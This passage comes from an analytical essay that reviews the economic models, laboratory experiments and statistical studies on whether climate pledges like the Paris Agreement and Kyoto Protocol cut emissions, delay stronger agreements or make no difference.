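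The actual Kyoto Protocol, with its average cut of 5%, hardly resembles a 37-fold effort. Eichner and Schopf have therefore shown that an ideal Kyoto could beat Paris, which supports the delay claim only if something like that ideal was available. They have also shown that Harstad's ranking is fragile, because changing one cost assumption reverses it. Nobody has measured that cost well enough to say which version is closer to the truth.

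### Whether pledges reward waiting

Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, economists at Toulouse, called pledge and review "completely inadequate" a few months before the Paris summit. They expected governments to delay cutting emissions, because a country that stays dependent on coal can ask for a softer target or more compensation when serious negotiations begin, and it loses that leverage if it cleans up early. Each government could also choose how to present its pledge. In 2015 the European Union promised a 40% cut from 1990 levels, while the United States promised 26–28% from 2005 levels, so outsiders had trouble telling which was doing more.

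Harstad's handbook chapter describes a similar mechanism, which contract economists call the hold-up problem. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit, while a country that has built nothing finds the same limit expensive and gets easier terms. Governments that expect this invest less. If investment falls far enough, a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement. Longer commitments reduce the problem, but they lock in targets that soon look too weak, because cuts become cheaper as clean capacity builds up. The five-year cycle that Kyoto and Paris share could be a compromise between the two.

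The waiting game supports the delay claim, though in it governments put off cuts deliberately, whereas Bracking blamed summits for absorbing attention. But it is not clear that pledges are to blame. Waiting benefits a government if it expects a negotiation in which others can press early movers to do more. That describes talks on a binding treaty better than Paris, where each state picks its own number. In Harstad's model, the best length for a commitment is the same under both procedures, so hold-up is no reason to prefer either procedure. Governments have less reason to hold back under a pledge system they expect to last.

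The economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Joseph Stiglitz have argued for replacing separate pledges with a common price on carbon. In the ten-country example, a self-interested country asked what it will cut answers 1. If it is asked what cut all ten should make, itself included, it answers 10, because its answer now also determines what the other nine cut. Cramton and Ockenfels call this principle "I will if you will". Real countries are not identical, so poor countries and coal producers would want a lower price than rich importers. Someone would also have to detect governments that agreed to the price and then quietly subsidised their coal plants.

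### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

One environmental treaty did get nearly every country to make deep cuts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. They have since tightened the limits several times and eliminated almost all use of the chemicals the protocol controls. Every UN member state has ratified it.

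In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the Columbia University economist Scott Barrett gave an influential account of why the Montreal Protocol worked. Ozone was an easier problem. Chemical companies were close to having substitutes, and the United States expected to gain from phasing out CFCs even if no other country did. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and they also had more time to comply. But Barrett puts particular weight on the treaty's trade restrictions, which banned members from trading in CFCs with countries outside it and later covered some products that contained them.

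Suppose the ten-country example includes a trade ban that lowers each side's payoff by 5 for every pair of countries it separates (Barrett doesn't use these numbers). When five countries have signed, a sixth gets 4.5 by staying out and 2 by joining. When six have signed, a seventh gets 12.5 by joining and 9.5 by staying out, and each later country has a stronger reason to join than the one before. Once all ten are in, the ban affects nobody, and a country that left would see its payoff drop from 50 to 36.5. The difficulty is getting six countries to sign. Montreal's negotiators addressed this by having the treaty take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore sign without the risk of being one of only a few members.

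A trade ban would be harder to use for climate than it was for CFCs, which were a small part of the economy, because almost everything that countries trade has carbon emissions behind it. So broad a ban would cost its members so much that outsiders might doubt they would enforce it. Economists have therefore looked at tariffs. Iverson (2024) models a scheme in which a first group of countries sets a carbon price, and everyone else must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the model, only the United States and the European Union stay in the first group, yet the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. That is still only a third of the efficient level, and it requires the United States to lead on carbon pricing, which does not look likely soon. Harstad sees another advantage in trade measures, because negotiators can return to more demanding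 bargaining if the measures discourage countries from leaving.

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that governments can get broad participation without giving up deep commitments, and critics of Paris often cite it for that reason. But it supports the claim that pledges delay stronger agreements only if governments could have agreed on a similar penalty for carbon and the pledges stopped them. The ozone talks don't suggest that soft agreements get in the way. Governments signed a framework convention in 1985 that required no cuts, and they agreed on binding limits two years later.

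### Early movers who make it cheaper for the rest

All of these models assume that cutting emissions is a cost which countries would like others to bear. Thomas Hale argues in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) that this is often wrong for climate policy. Cuts can also bring private benefits, such as cleaner air in the country that makes them. Some countries want to act much more than others do. Action also has increasing returns, because early buyers of a technology bring its price down for later ones. On this view, the main difficulty is getting enough countries to start. In the working-paper version, Hale says that the Paris Agreement has this logic at its core. Its repeated pledges are meant to change what governments want over time, more than to bind them.

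In the ten-country example, if early movers bring the cost of cutting emissions down to a quarter of what it was, each country acting purely for itself cuts 4. Together they cut 40 without any agreement, compared with 28 with pledges at the old cost.

This is the mechanism behind Jacobs's argument that targets and subsidies made solar panels cheap, and it gives the enabling claim its strongest theoretical support. But the arithmetic is the same whatever makes costs fall, so Hale's theory supports the enabling claim only if the pledges caused the early moves. If Germany and most other early movers acted only to build up their industries, increasing returns would explain the fall in costs, and the no-effect claim would still be right about the summits.

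One way to test Hale against the free-riding models is to look at how countries respond to each other. In Harstad's dynamic version, a country that emits less gives the others room to emit more. Hale's theory implies that when one country does more, others will too. The political scientist Justin Melnick finds that countries do tend to respond this way, and he suggests that governments learn from policies that succeed elsewhere. Some of the pattern may reflect common causes, such as cheaper solar panels from China reaching every country at once.

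Spillovers can also make countries less likely to join a treaty. In a model summarised by the London School of Economics (LSE), members of an agreement develop clean technology. If they share it with outsiders, 40% fewer countries join than if they don't, because countries can benefit without joining. The outsiders later adopt the technology anyway. Such an agreement would look like a failure if judged by its number of signatories, even though it was spreading clean energy in the way Hale describes.

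### Conflict inside countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue that climate policy depends on a domestic conflict between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. Using quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials, they found little evidence of free riding, in which governments hold back on climate policy because others do. Governments pass climate laws whatever other countries are doing, with or without a treaty to control free riders. The American senators who objected to Kyoto's exemption for China made a free-rider argument. Aklin and Mildenberger's account leaves open whether that was their real reason or a respectable way to defend coal interests.

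Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that Aklin and Mildenberger have misread the models they criticise. According to Aklin and Mildenberger, a free-riding problem implies that countries will match one another's policies and do nothing without a treaty. But in the ten-country example, each country cuts 1 whatever the others do, without any agreement. Governments can therefore act on their own and still be free riding, provided that they do much less than they would if they counted everyone's gains. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right on this point. But it also means that free riding is hard to detect by watching who acts first, which weakens any confident claim that it is what holds governments back.

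The two explanations can both be true. Domestic conflict may decide whether a country cuts 0.5 or 1.5 when left to itself, while free riding explains why it doesn't cut 10. But they lead to different views of the summits. If domestic conflict matters most, a new enforcement clause would change little, because a government that had failed to overcome domestic opposition would refuse to sign, or would sign and then leave. Canada, for example, withdrew from Kyoto although its target was legally binding.

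On its own, the domestic account comes closest to the no-effect claim, since policy follows whoever wins at home. But pledges could still matter by helping one side. Campaigners can hold a minister to a published target. In survey experiments in ten high-emitting countries, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger's *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* found that a foreign government's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional. That fits poorly with the idea of "I will if you will". A coal company can also cite a 2050 target as a reason not to close its plants now. Which side benefits more from a pledge probably depends on the country, and above all on whether anyone there can enforce it.

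## What experiments with pledges have found

The bargaining models' conclusions differ partly because the models rest on different assumptions about how governments respond to one another's promises. Economists cannot rerun the Paris summit under other rules, but they can run experiments that randomly assign volunteers to groups with different rules and see what they do with real money. Most of these experiments use some version of a public goods game, which is the ten-country example with people in place of countries. Contributions help the whole group, but each player does better by free riding.

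### Groups that graded one another

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, designed a game to resemble the Paris procedure. They put 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five. Each player received five cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed, cheap or expensive, paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Each player also stood to lose €20 in a "catastrophe". The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Above 50, its probability fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100. A group had just 25 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

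Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount. They contributed in two stages, and after the first they could see what everyone else had given. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's earnings.

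In every version, groups pledged less than their target on average and contributed less than they had pledged. Grading raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. It worked best when players graded one another at the end. Those groups contributed 19% more than groups without grading, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62% rather than 84%. Even that result is weak evidence, since a difference this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time if grading had no effect. In the other two versions with grading, contributions did not differ significantly from those of ungraded groups.

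Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but players who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. A few players who pledged a lot and gave little could greatly reduce their group's total. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those had a member who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 such members, and their other members responded by cutting their own contributions in the second stage.

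Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review harmed cooperation, and they recommended adding other measures to it instead of replacing it. This is weak evidence against the delay claim. But all four versions of the experiment included targets and pledges, so it tests the effect of review and cannot show whether pledging itself helped or hurt.

### Pledges that a partner can refuse

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got a more encouraging result. They had 310 students at the University of Auckland play 20 rounds in pairs, with partners redrawn at random each round. Each player had 12 units per round, and every unit that either player contributed paid 0.75 to each of them. In the comparison version, players chose their own contributions. In the other three versions, they made pledges, saw each other's and voted on them. The pledges took effect automatically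 if both players accepted; otherwise nobody contributed and each player received a fallback payment.

In one version, the fallback payment was always 12, the amount players would have if neither contributed. In the other two, it was equally likely to be 6 or 18, and players learned which before pledging in one of these and after pledging in the other. In Harstad's model, uncertainty about other countries' patience pushes pledges up. The model implies that players should pledge all 12 units if they don't yet know their fallback payments, and next to nothing if the payment is fixed.

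Average pledges were 6.2 units under uncertainty and 7.6 with the fixed payment. Players in all three pledge versions earned about 10% more than players in the comparison version. With the fixed payment, contributions averaged 5.5 units, against 2.6 in the comparison version. They did not decline over the 20 rounds, although contributions usually do when people repeat such games.

The likely explanation is that a veto protects generous players. Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and their partner pledges 6. If both accept, the generous player gets 13.5 and the partner gets 19.5. Refusing would lower the generous player's payoff by 1.5 and the partner's by 7.5. Players can therefore pledge high without fear of exploitation, and they have a reason not to pledge too low.

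In Magdeburg, players who disapproved of a pledge could only give it a bad grade, while in Auckland they could cancel the whole deal, and accepted pledges were binding. The Auckland students also had just one partner at a time and 20 rounds to learn. Lippert and Tremewan conclude that the Paris procedure may be useful, but Paris is more like the Magdeburg game on the two points that seem to matter most, whether pledges are binding and whether they can be vetoed.

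### Promises that players kept because they were easy

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a game in which players could stay out of the agreement. The 371 participants, from the National University of Singapore, played online in groups of three. Players produced something harmful rather than contributing to something good. Each chose an output between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 per unit, but total output raised the probability of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. That probability was total output divided by 100, then squared, so a group producing 50 units faced a 25% risk and a group producing 100 faced certain disaster. Purely selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, while 19.2 each would be best for the group.

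After three ordinary rounds, some groups continued as before, while others went through a pledging procedure every three rounds. Players pledged a maximum output, the group put the pledges to a majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In some versions, members who exceeded their pledge paid a penalty for each extra unit. In some, players also gave one another reputation points, and the experimenters planted a tree in the name of whoever finished first.

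None of this reduced output, which averaged 23.5 units per player in the ordinary game and between 23.2 and 24.0 in the five other versions. In the version with pledges alone, 85% of players joined, and they kept within their pledges about 90% of the time. But the average pledge was to produce at most 25.4 units, more than players produced in the ordinary game, which had no pledges. Only a third of pledges were below the player's own output in the first three rounds. Penalties raised compliance to 98% but left output unchanged, because players could avoid them by pledging a high maximum or by not joining.

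This is the strongest experimental support for the no-effect claim. Most players promised roughly what they were going to do anyway and then kept their promises, so the agreement would look successful if judged by membership and compliance. Output was no higher than without pledges, which counts against a strong delay claim, since that claim might predict that players would treat an agreement as permission to produce more. In the earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues review, announcing non-binding pledges also mostly left average contributions unchanged, although letting players talk freely sometimes helped.

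### One commitment for everyone

Supporters of a common carbon price argue that negotiators would ask more of everyone than they would offer by themselves. Schmidt and Ockenfels tested that argument, which Ockenfels had helped develop, in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021). They recruited 500 participants in Munich and put them in groups of four. In the main experiment, group members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the group's investments. Players chose whether to negotiate, exchanged proposals for three minutes and then decided how much to invest. They did this five times with reshuffled groups.

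Some groups negotiated individual commitments, with each player setting only her own, as in Paris. Others had to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each participant, as the Kyoto negotiators tried to do. A third set negotiated a single minimum for everyone, set at the lowest proposal. The table gives average commitments and investments as percentages of what would have been best for the group.

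| What the group negotiated | Committed, if binding | Invested, if binding | Committed, if not binding | Invested, if not binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| A separate figure for each participant | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| One minimum for all participants | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

Groups with a single minimum did best whether or not it was binding, as supporters of a common price would expect. Groups that had to agree on a separate figure for each participant did so only 43% of the time. In a control experiment with identical players, the two kinds of group invested about the same (58% with separate figures, 57% with a single minimum), so the single minimum seems to help mainly because unequal parties don't have to argue over who should do more.

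In the table, players whose individual pledges were not binding promised 65% and delivered 34%. When the pledges were binding, players promised 40% and delivered 45%. Making individual pledges enforceable raised investment by 11 percentage points, while negotiating a common minimum raised it by 18 points even though nobody enforced it. If that carried over to climate, critics who want to make the Paris pledges binding would be asking for the less effective reform. However, Schmidt and Ockenfels did not include groups that made no commitments, so their experiment cannot show whether individual pledges were better than none. They also warn that the lowest-proposal rule would break down among nearly 200 countries, since a single reluctant government could lower the minimum to zero, and they suggest starting with a few large emitters.

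*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) reports a more realistic test, run as six one-day conferences with German and Swiss student clubs that simulate UN meetings. Each conference had 20 delegates in two committees, and each committee had one delegate for each of the same ten parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia. Delegates prepared for almost eight hours on average. One committee agreed on a non-binding global goal, and its members then set their own binding national targets. The other negotiated one carbon price, which was binding on everyone who voted for it.

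Across 2030, 2040 and 2050, the committees that negotiated a carbon price cut emissions by about 20% on average, and those that negotiated national targets cut them by about 5%. With only six conferences, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.163), though it was statistically significant for 2050 alone. Both kinds of committee let emissions rise by about 8% by 2030, so the carbon price mostly led committees to promise larger cuts for a distant year.

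The carbon price won support from 93% of delegations, compared with 80% for national targets, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered their votes in exchange for a lower price. They had a reason to bargain, because the rules included a border tax on goods from countries outside the agreement. The committees with national targets had no such penalty. Some of the carbon price's advantage may therefore come from the border tax, the kind of trade measure that held the Montreal Protocol together.

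### Ratchets and smaller steps

Jacobs and other defenders of Paris put much of their hope in the ratchet. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested a strict version in which players could never contribute less than they had in the previous round. The 368 participants played in groups of four that stayed together for five rounds, and the ratchet applied in some of the groups. Each player received 100 units per round, and each unit contributed paid 0.5 to every member.

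The ratchet made people cautious at first. In the first round they contributed 20.9 units on average with the ratchet and 46.4 without it, presumably because a generous player could not lower her contribution if the others took advantage of her. By the last round, contributions had risen to 35.6 units with the ratchet and fallen to 11.1 without it. The averages over all five rounds were almost the same, at 28.7 with the ratchet and 31.5 without it.

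The researchers conclude that ratcheting doesn't promote cooperation. That may be too strong, since the groups with a ratchet were contributing three times as much as the others by the end, and one more round like the fifth would have put their total contributions ahead. But the ratchet in this game applied to actual contributions and nobody could break it, whereas Paris applies a weaker expectation to pledges. A government that fears being locked in by Paris can also lower its pledge or leave.

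Splitting each round into five smaller decisions had a much larger effect. Contributions roughly doubled, to 59.5 units without the ratchet and 58.4 with it. Players could put in a little, see whether the others did the same and then add more, so they risked less at each step. Gallier and colleagues take this as support for making climate commitments more often than every five years. A government cannot adjust its power stations as quickly as a student can add ten units, so the gain would surely be smaller in practice, but the general point about small steps seems sensible.

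### Known and unknown danger points

In the Magdeburg game, nobody knew exactly how many chips would avert the catastrophe, which greatly affected the incentives. Above 50 chips, each extra chip lowered the risk by two percentage points. With €20 at stake, that was worth €0.40 to each player, or €0.45 with the €0.05 return. An expensive chip cost €1, so a selfish player would keep it, even though giving it would have been worth €2.25 to the group.

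Now suppose everyone knows that the catastrophe happens if the group gives fewer than 75 chips, and never otherwise. If the other four players have given 60, the fifth can prevent it by giving five cheap chips and ten expensive ones. This costs her €10.50 and saves her €20, so even a selfish player will contribute if she trusts the others to do their part. Economists call this a coordination game.

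The same two economists had tested this difference four years earlier in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew where the danger point was, cooperation to avoid it was nearly assured. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but when the location of the danger point was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. They offered this as an explanation of why governments agree on a temperature limit and then act as if they were blind to the risk. A limit of 2°C is a target that negotiators chose, and nobody knows whether a catastrophe lies just beyond it. (Nobody knows where the danger points for AI are either.)

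In a 2014 follow-up, they found that better science helps only if it reduces the uncertainty past a certain point. The payoffs of the 2016 game suggest why. The danger point could lie anywhere within a range of 50 chips, and that range would have to shrink to about 21 before a player would gain by contributing one more expensive chip. Narrowing it only to 30 would leave a selfish player just as unwilling to contribute.

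Groups can also cope fairly well with a target that gets harder over time, if they know what it is. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, had groups of six divide a £100 fund that stood for both wealth and emissions. Their combined demands had to fit within 60% of the fund at first, and that limit fell to 30% by the last of eight rounds. A group that never agreed kept only a tenth of its money. Between 86% and 100% of groups reached a deal, depending on the version of the experiment, though many did so only after the target had tightened. When some players were rich and others poor, early success depended mainly on how much the rich gave up at the start.

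### Students and governments

These games assign groups to different rules at random, so a difference in behavior larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the rules. The emissions record allows no such comparison, because it doesn't show what countries would have emitted without their pledges. It is much less certain that the same rules would change what governments do.

The players earned about €7 to €20 for sessions of 30 to 90 minutes and could not lose money of their own. They answered to nobody, whereas a minister who makes a pledge has to face voters, a finance ministry and perhaps a coal company, and will often have left office before the pledge falls due. The groups had two to six members, who could see exactly what the others did, while governments' pledges are hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that free riding generally gets worse in larger groups. We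 can therefore infer very little about the Paris Agreement from the sizes of these effects.

The games also leave out most of what the enabling claim depends on. No player could make contributing cheaper for the next one, as early buyers of solar panels did, and no judge could order a player to keep a promise. Most of the games are a poor test of the delay claim too, because players had no stronger agreement that a weak one might have displaced. The experiments test a narrower mechanism, whether people do more when they have made a promise in front of others. The results show fairly consistently that promises players can set for themselves and break without penalty change behavior a little at most.

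The Model UN conferences partly address the objection about students. For most parties, delegates chose national targets close to the real Paris pledges, and Hofmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the delegates took their roles seriously. But the delegates had spent hours researching their countries' positions, so the match may only show that they had read the pledges.

### Shaming governments that fall short

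The Paris Agreement relies on governments being embarrassed when they miss their pledges, and neither grades nor reputation points did much to embarrass students. Voters may respond differently. The political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this in survey experiments with national samples of Americans, published in 2022. Respondents who read that foreign countries had criticised the United States over the agreement became more supportive of complying with it. The criticism had the most effect when the government had done part of what it promised, rather than all or none of it. Officials could weaken the effect by answering the criticism. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

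This lends some support to the enabling claim, because a published pledge gives critics something to measure a government against. But respondents gave an opinion a few minutes after reading a short text, which doesn't show that they would change their vote. Shaming might also make governments promise less. In the Singapore game, the share of pledges below a player's earlier output fell from 33% to 16% when players also rated one another, though the drop is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

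In a survey published in 2023, Astrid Dannenberg, who co-designed the Magdeburg game, and three colleagues asked 910 registered COP delegates about naming and shaming. The delegates widely accepted the practice and thought it worked best in countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges. If they are right, shaming works best on the governments that need it least. Because the respondents had a stake in the process, the survey is better evidence of what delegates believe about shaming than of its effects.

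### Small steps and support for costly policy

The delay claim depends on modest measures weakening support for stronger ones, and two well-known sets of survey experiments provide some evidence that they do. In a study of more than 14,000 people in Japan, reported in 2017, Seth Werfel asked a randomly chosen group to list what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely than others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among people who had done more. They seemed to conclude that individuals were already dealing with the problem.

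David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in 2019, in six experiments on a carbon tax, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for the tax fell when the researchers also offered a painless alternative, enrolling households in green electricity unless they opted out. The effect went away when the researchers told people how little the alternative would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax.

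Other researchers have had trouble finding the same pattern. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in 2021 that drawing attention to people's own green behavior rarely reduces their support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. The effect probably depends on whether people think the small step is enough.

None of these experiments used an international pledge as the small step. Household energy saving and green electricity are things people do or receive, while a summit declaration is a promise about the future that most voters never hear about. The nearest evidence is the ten-country survey by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in which an unconditional pledge by a foreign government raised support for ambitious policy at home. The delay claim predicts the opposite, but respondents were reacting to another country's promise, and complacency would be more likely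 after a promise by their own government.

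## Statistical studies of whether treaties and laws cut emissions

Governments choose which climate treaties to join, and those that join are often the ones that were going to cut emissions anyway. Statisticians call this problem selection. It is a large part of why researchers with much the same data on the Kyoto Protocol have reached opposite conclusions.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

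One way to estimate a treaty's effect is to compare members with non-members. Suppose country A accepts a target and its emissions fall from 100 to 96 over ten years, while country B has no target and its emissions rise from 100 to 110. Subtracting B's change from A's suggests that the target cut emissions by 14. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate, and it is right only if A's emissions would have grown as fast as B's without the target. If A's emissions had been flat for the previous decade while B's were already rising, the target probably cut them by only about 4.

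Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, found that from 1980 emissions were fairly stable in the countries that later accepted Kyoto targets and already rising in the others. A simple comparison of the two groups showed a large and highly significant effect, which disappeared once Almer and Winkler allowed for these earlier trends.

Researchers can also use old forecasts to estimate what emissions would have been without the treaty. Emissions in the European Union and Japan from 2008 to 2012 were at least 20% below central projections made after governments adopted the Protocol, according to Climate Strategies, a research network. But the forecasters did not foresee the deep recession that began in 2008, so some of the gap is surely forecasting error.

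### Conflicting estimates for Kyoto

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, tried to correct for selection by finding better comparison countries. Their data covered 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. Using all of these countries, they estimated that those with targets emitted about 19% less than they would have without targets. They then estimated how likely each country was to accept a target, given its growth in GDP, population and emissions, and compared countries with similar likelihoods. The estimate fell to 10%, and to 7% when they also used these likelihoods to weight the countries. The researchers consider 7% the most reliable figure.

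Since each correction for selection made the effect smaller, a better correction might shrink it further. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso acknowledge that the countries with targets might have made the same effort without a treaty, and their data give some reason to suspect this. Among high-income countries, the emissions of those with and without targets began to diverge in the early 1990s, before the Protocol existed and about ten years before most governments ratified it. Britain was then replacing coal with gas, and much of East Germany's heavy industry was closing.

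Almer and Winkler used a different method, called synthetic control. For each country with a target, they built an artificial comparison country from a weighted average of places without targets:

effect in a given year = country's emissions − (weight₁ × emissions of place 1 + weight₂ × emissions of place 2 + …)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researchers chose weights that made the mixture resemble the real country before the treaty, in its emissions and in features such as income and population growth. If a mixture tracked Canada's emissions closely until Canada ratified the Protocol in 2002, its later emissions are an estimate of what Canada would have emitted without a target.

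They did this for 15 Western countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain. They built one set of comparisons from middle- and high-income countries without targets, and another from US states. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and its states had emissions trends closer to those of the countries with targets. To judge whether a gap was unusually large, they built artificial versions of 19 places that had no target. They counted an effect as significant only if the gap, relative to how well the method had fitted beforehand, was larger than in all 19.

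Almer and Winkler found no significant emissions cut in any of the 15 countries in any year when compared with other countries. Compared with US states, they found only one, a 12% cut in Belgium in 2005. Moving the starting date to 1997 or 2004 made little difference. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

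Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but estimated the effect for all the ratifying countries together, finding that they emitted about 7% less than they would have without the Protocol. In an interview with Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*, she argues that studies of individual countries miss the point of a collective agreement.

Pooling the countries also makes a small effect easier to detect. Almer and Winkler's artificial countries typically differed from the real ones by 2% to 19% even before ratification. Errors of that size would make a 7% cut hard to detect in one country, but averaging over many countries cancels much of the noise. Both results could therefore be right if Kyoto had a real effect too small to detect country by country.

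But if that were the whole explanation, Almer and Winkler's estimates would be scattered around a 7% cut. Instead, 11 of their 15 countries emitted more than their US-based comparisons in 2008, and the 15 averaged about 8% more. Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* reports Winkler's view that Kyoto may in some cases have hindered countries' efforts to cut emissions, which would support the delay claim.

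That seems to read too much into the numbers. The same comparison puts Norway's 2010 emissions 77% above what they would have been without Kyoto, and a treaty is unlikely to have caused an increase that large. Recession and cheap shale gas were reducing American emissions at the time, so the comparison with US states probably made countries with targets look worse than they were. Some targets were also very loose. The EU's internal division of its Kyoto target let Spain emit 15% more than in 1990, and Spain is one of the countries where Almer and Winkler find persistently higher emissions.

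Kyoto probably cut its members' domestic emissions by between 0 and 7%. Industrialised countries emitted about 44% of the world's 31.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2009. A 7% cut across those countries, excluding the United States, would be around 0.6 billion tonnes a year, less than one year's growth in global emissions at the pace of the 2000s.

### Emissions that moved abroad

The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions in the country that produced them. A country could therefore meet its target by closing a steel mill and importing steel from a country that had no target, which economists call carbon leakage. This would show up in the first country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what its people consume and invest in, wherever the goods are made.

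Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated Kyoto's effect on both measures. To deal with selection, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument, meaning that they used only the variation in Kyoto commitments that Court membership could predict. Governments that like international treaties tended to join both the Court and Kyoto, but the Court has no obvious influence on emissions.

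The working-paper version of *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* found that Kyoto cut domestic emissions by 7% but did not lower carbon footprints. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by 17 percentage points. In another paper, on the carbon content of trade, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that countries with targets imported about 8% more carbon embodied in goods from countries without them, and that these imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive.

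If these results are right, some of the reductions in the other studies were emissions that moved to other countries. Leakage also biases those studies' estimates, because when a factory moves from a country with a target to a comparison country, emissions fall in the first and rise in the second, so the estimated reduction counts the move twice. Kyoto also let rich countries earn credits by paying for cuts in developing ones, which lowered emissions in some comparison countries and biased the estimates the other way, though probably by less.

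The leakage estimates depend heavily on the instrument, Court membership. Governments that support international courts may also support environmental rules at home, so Court membership could predict emissions for reasons unrelated to Kyoto. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso combined Court membership with two other instruments and got an implausibly large effect of about 26%, and a standard test cast doubt on whether the instruments were valid. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most Kyoto members ratified, so it is hard to separate leakage from the general growth of Chinese exports.

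### Whether treaties in other fields do better

Kyoto may just have been a badly designed treaty. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined treaties of every kind, using methods medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which had results detailed enough to combine statistically.

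Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice the researchers found that might make these other treaties more effective, and Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* recommends it to policymakers. Kyoto did have a penalty, which required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next commitment period. But a government could avoid this by not joining the next period, and Canada withdrew from the protocol.

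The finding on enforcement fits Scott Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol, in which trade restrictions kept countries in the treaty. However, governments presumably accept enforcement most readily where they already want to comply. They often do in trade, because each country gains directly from access to the others' markets. The selection problem therefore affects which treaties have penalties as well as who joins them. Adding a penalty to a climate treaty might mainly reduce its membership, as the bargaining models would predict.

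Hoffman and colleagues also found that the treaties that worked did so by changing norms and expectations among governments, rather than through slower legal processes. This gives some support to defenders of the Paris Agreement, who rely on peer pressure, but less to the version of the enabling claim in which a non-binding pledge gradually becomes law.

### What national climate laws achieved

A treaty cuts emissions only if governments or companies then act at home. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared countries as they accumulated climate laws and found that each new law was associated with a 0.78% fall in CO2 per unit of GDP over its first three years and a 1.79% fall after that. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law.

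Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, applied the same approach to a larger set of policies, including regulations and subsidies, in rich countries and six large emerging economies. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, instead used a computer model to search each country's emissions, sector by sector, for sudden drops that did not appear in comparison countries. They then checked whether governments had introduced or tightened a policy shortly before each drop.

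| Study | Policies and countries | Estimated CO2 saving |
|---|---|---|
| Eskander and Fankhauser | 1,092 laws, 133 countries, 1999–2016 | 1.3–5.9 billion tonnes a year |
| Arvanitopoulos and colleagues | 3,917 policies, 43 countries, 2000–2022 | 3.1 billion tonnes in 2022 |
| Stechemesser and colleagues | 1,500 policies, 41 countries, 1998–2022 | 0.6–1.8 billion tonnes in total |

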